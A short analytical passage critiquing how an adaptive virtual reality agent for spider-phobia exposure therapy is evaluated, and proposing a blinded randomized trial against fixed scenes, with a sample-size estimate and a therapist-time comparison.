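An agent could pass all of these tests and still not help patients recover. The Alberta researchers draw no conclusions about health outcomes, but they expect their system to help patients at least as much as the rules do, because it controlled anxiety better. This assumes that time spent at a chosen fear level predicts recovery, which is unproven.

An adaptive system has to improve on treatments that already work well. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues cite an early trial in which 83% of patients given virtual reality exposure for a fear of spiders improved significantly, while none on the waiting list did. Most such treatments use the same planned scenes for every patient. Comparing an adaptive system with a waiting list would therefore show only that exposure works, which is well established.

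A useful trial would randomly assign patients to the adaptive system or to planned scenes of the same length, then test some time later how close they can come to a real spider. The person running that test should not know which treatment the patient had. If planned scenes help 83% of patients and the adaptive system helps 90%, the trial would need about 370 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

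Adaptation could be worthwhile even if patients recover no better, because the Alberta team also wants to spare therapists the work of choosing each spider. If saving that work is the goal, the trial has to show that patients do about as well with the agent choosing as with a therapist choosing, within a margin agreed beforehand. It also has to record the minutes of therapist time each method takes, including time spent watching the agent.
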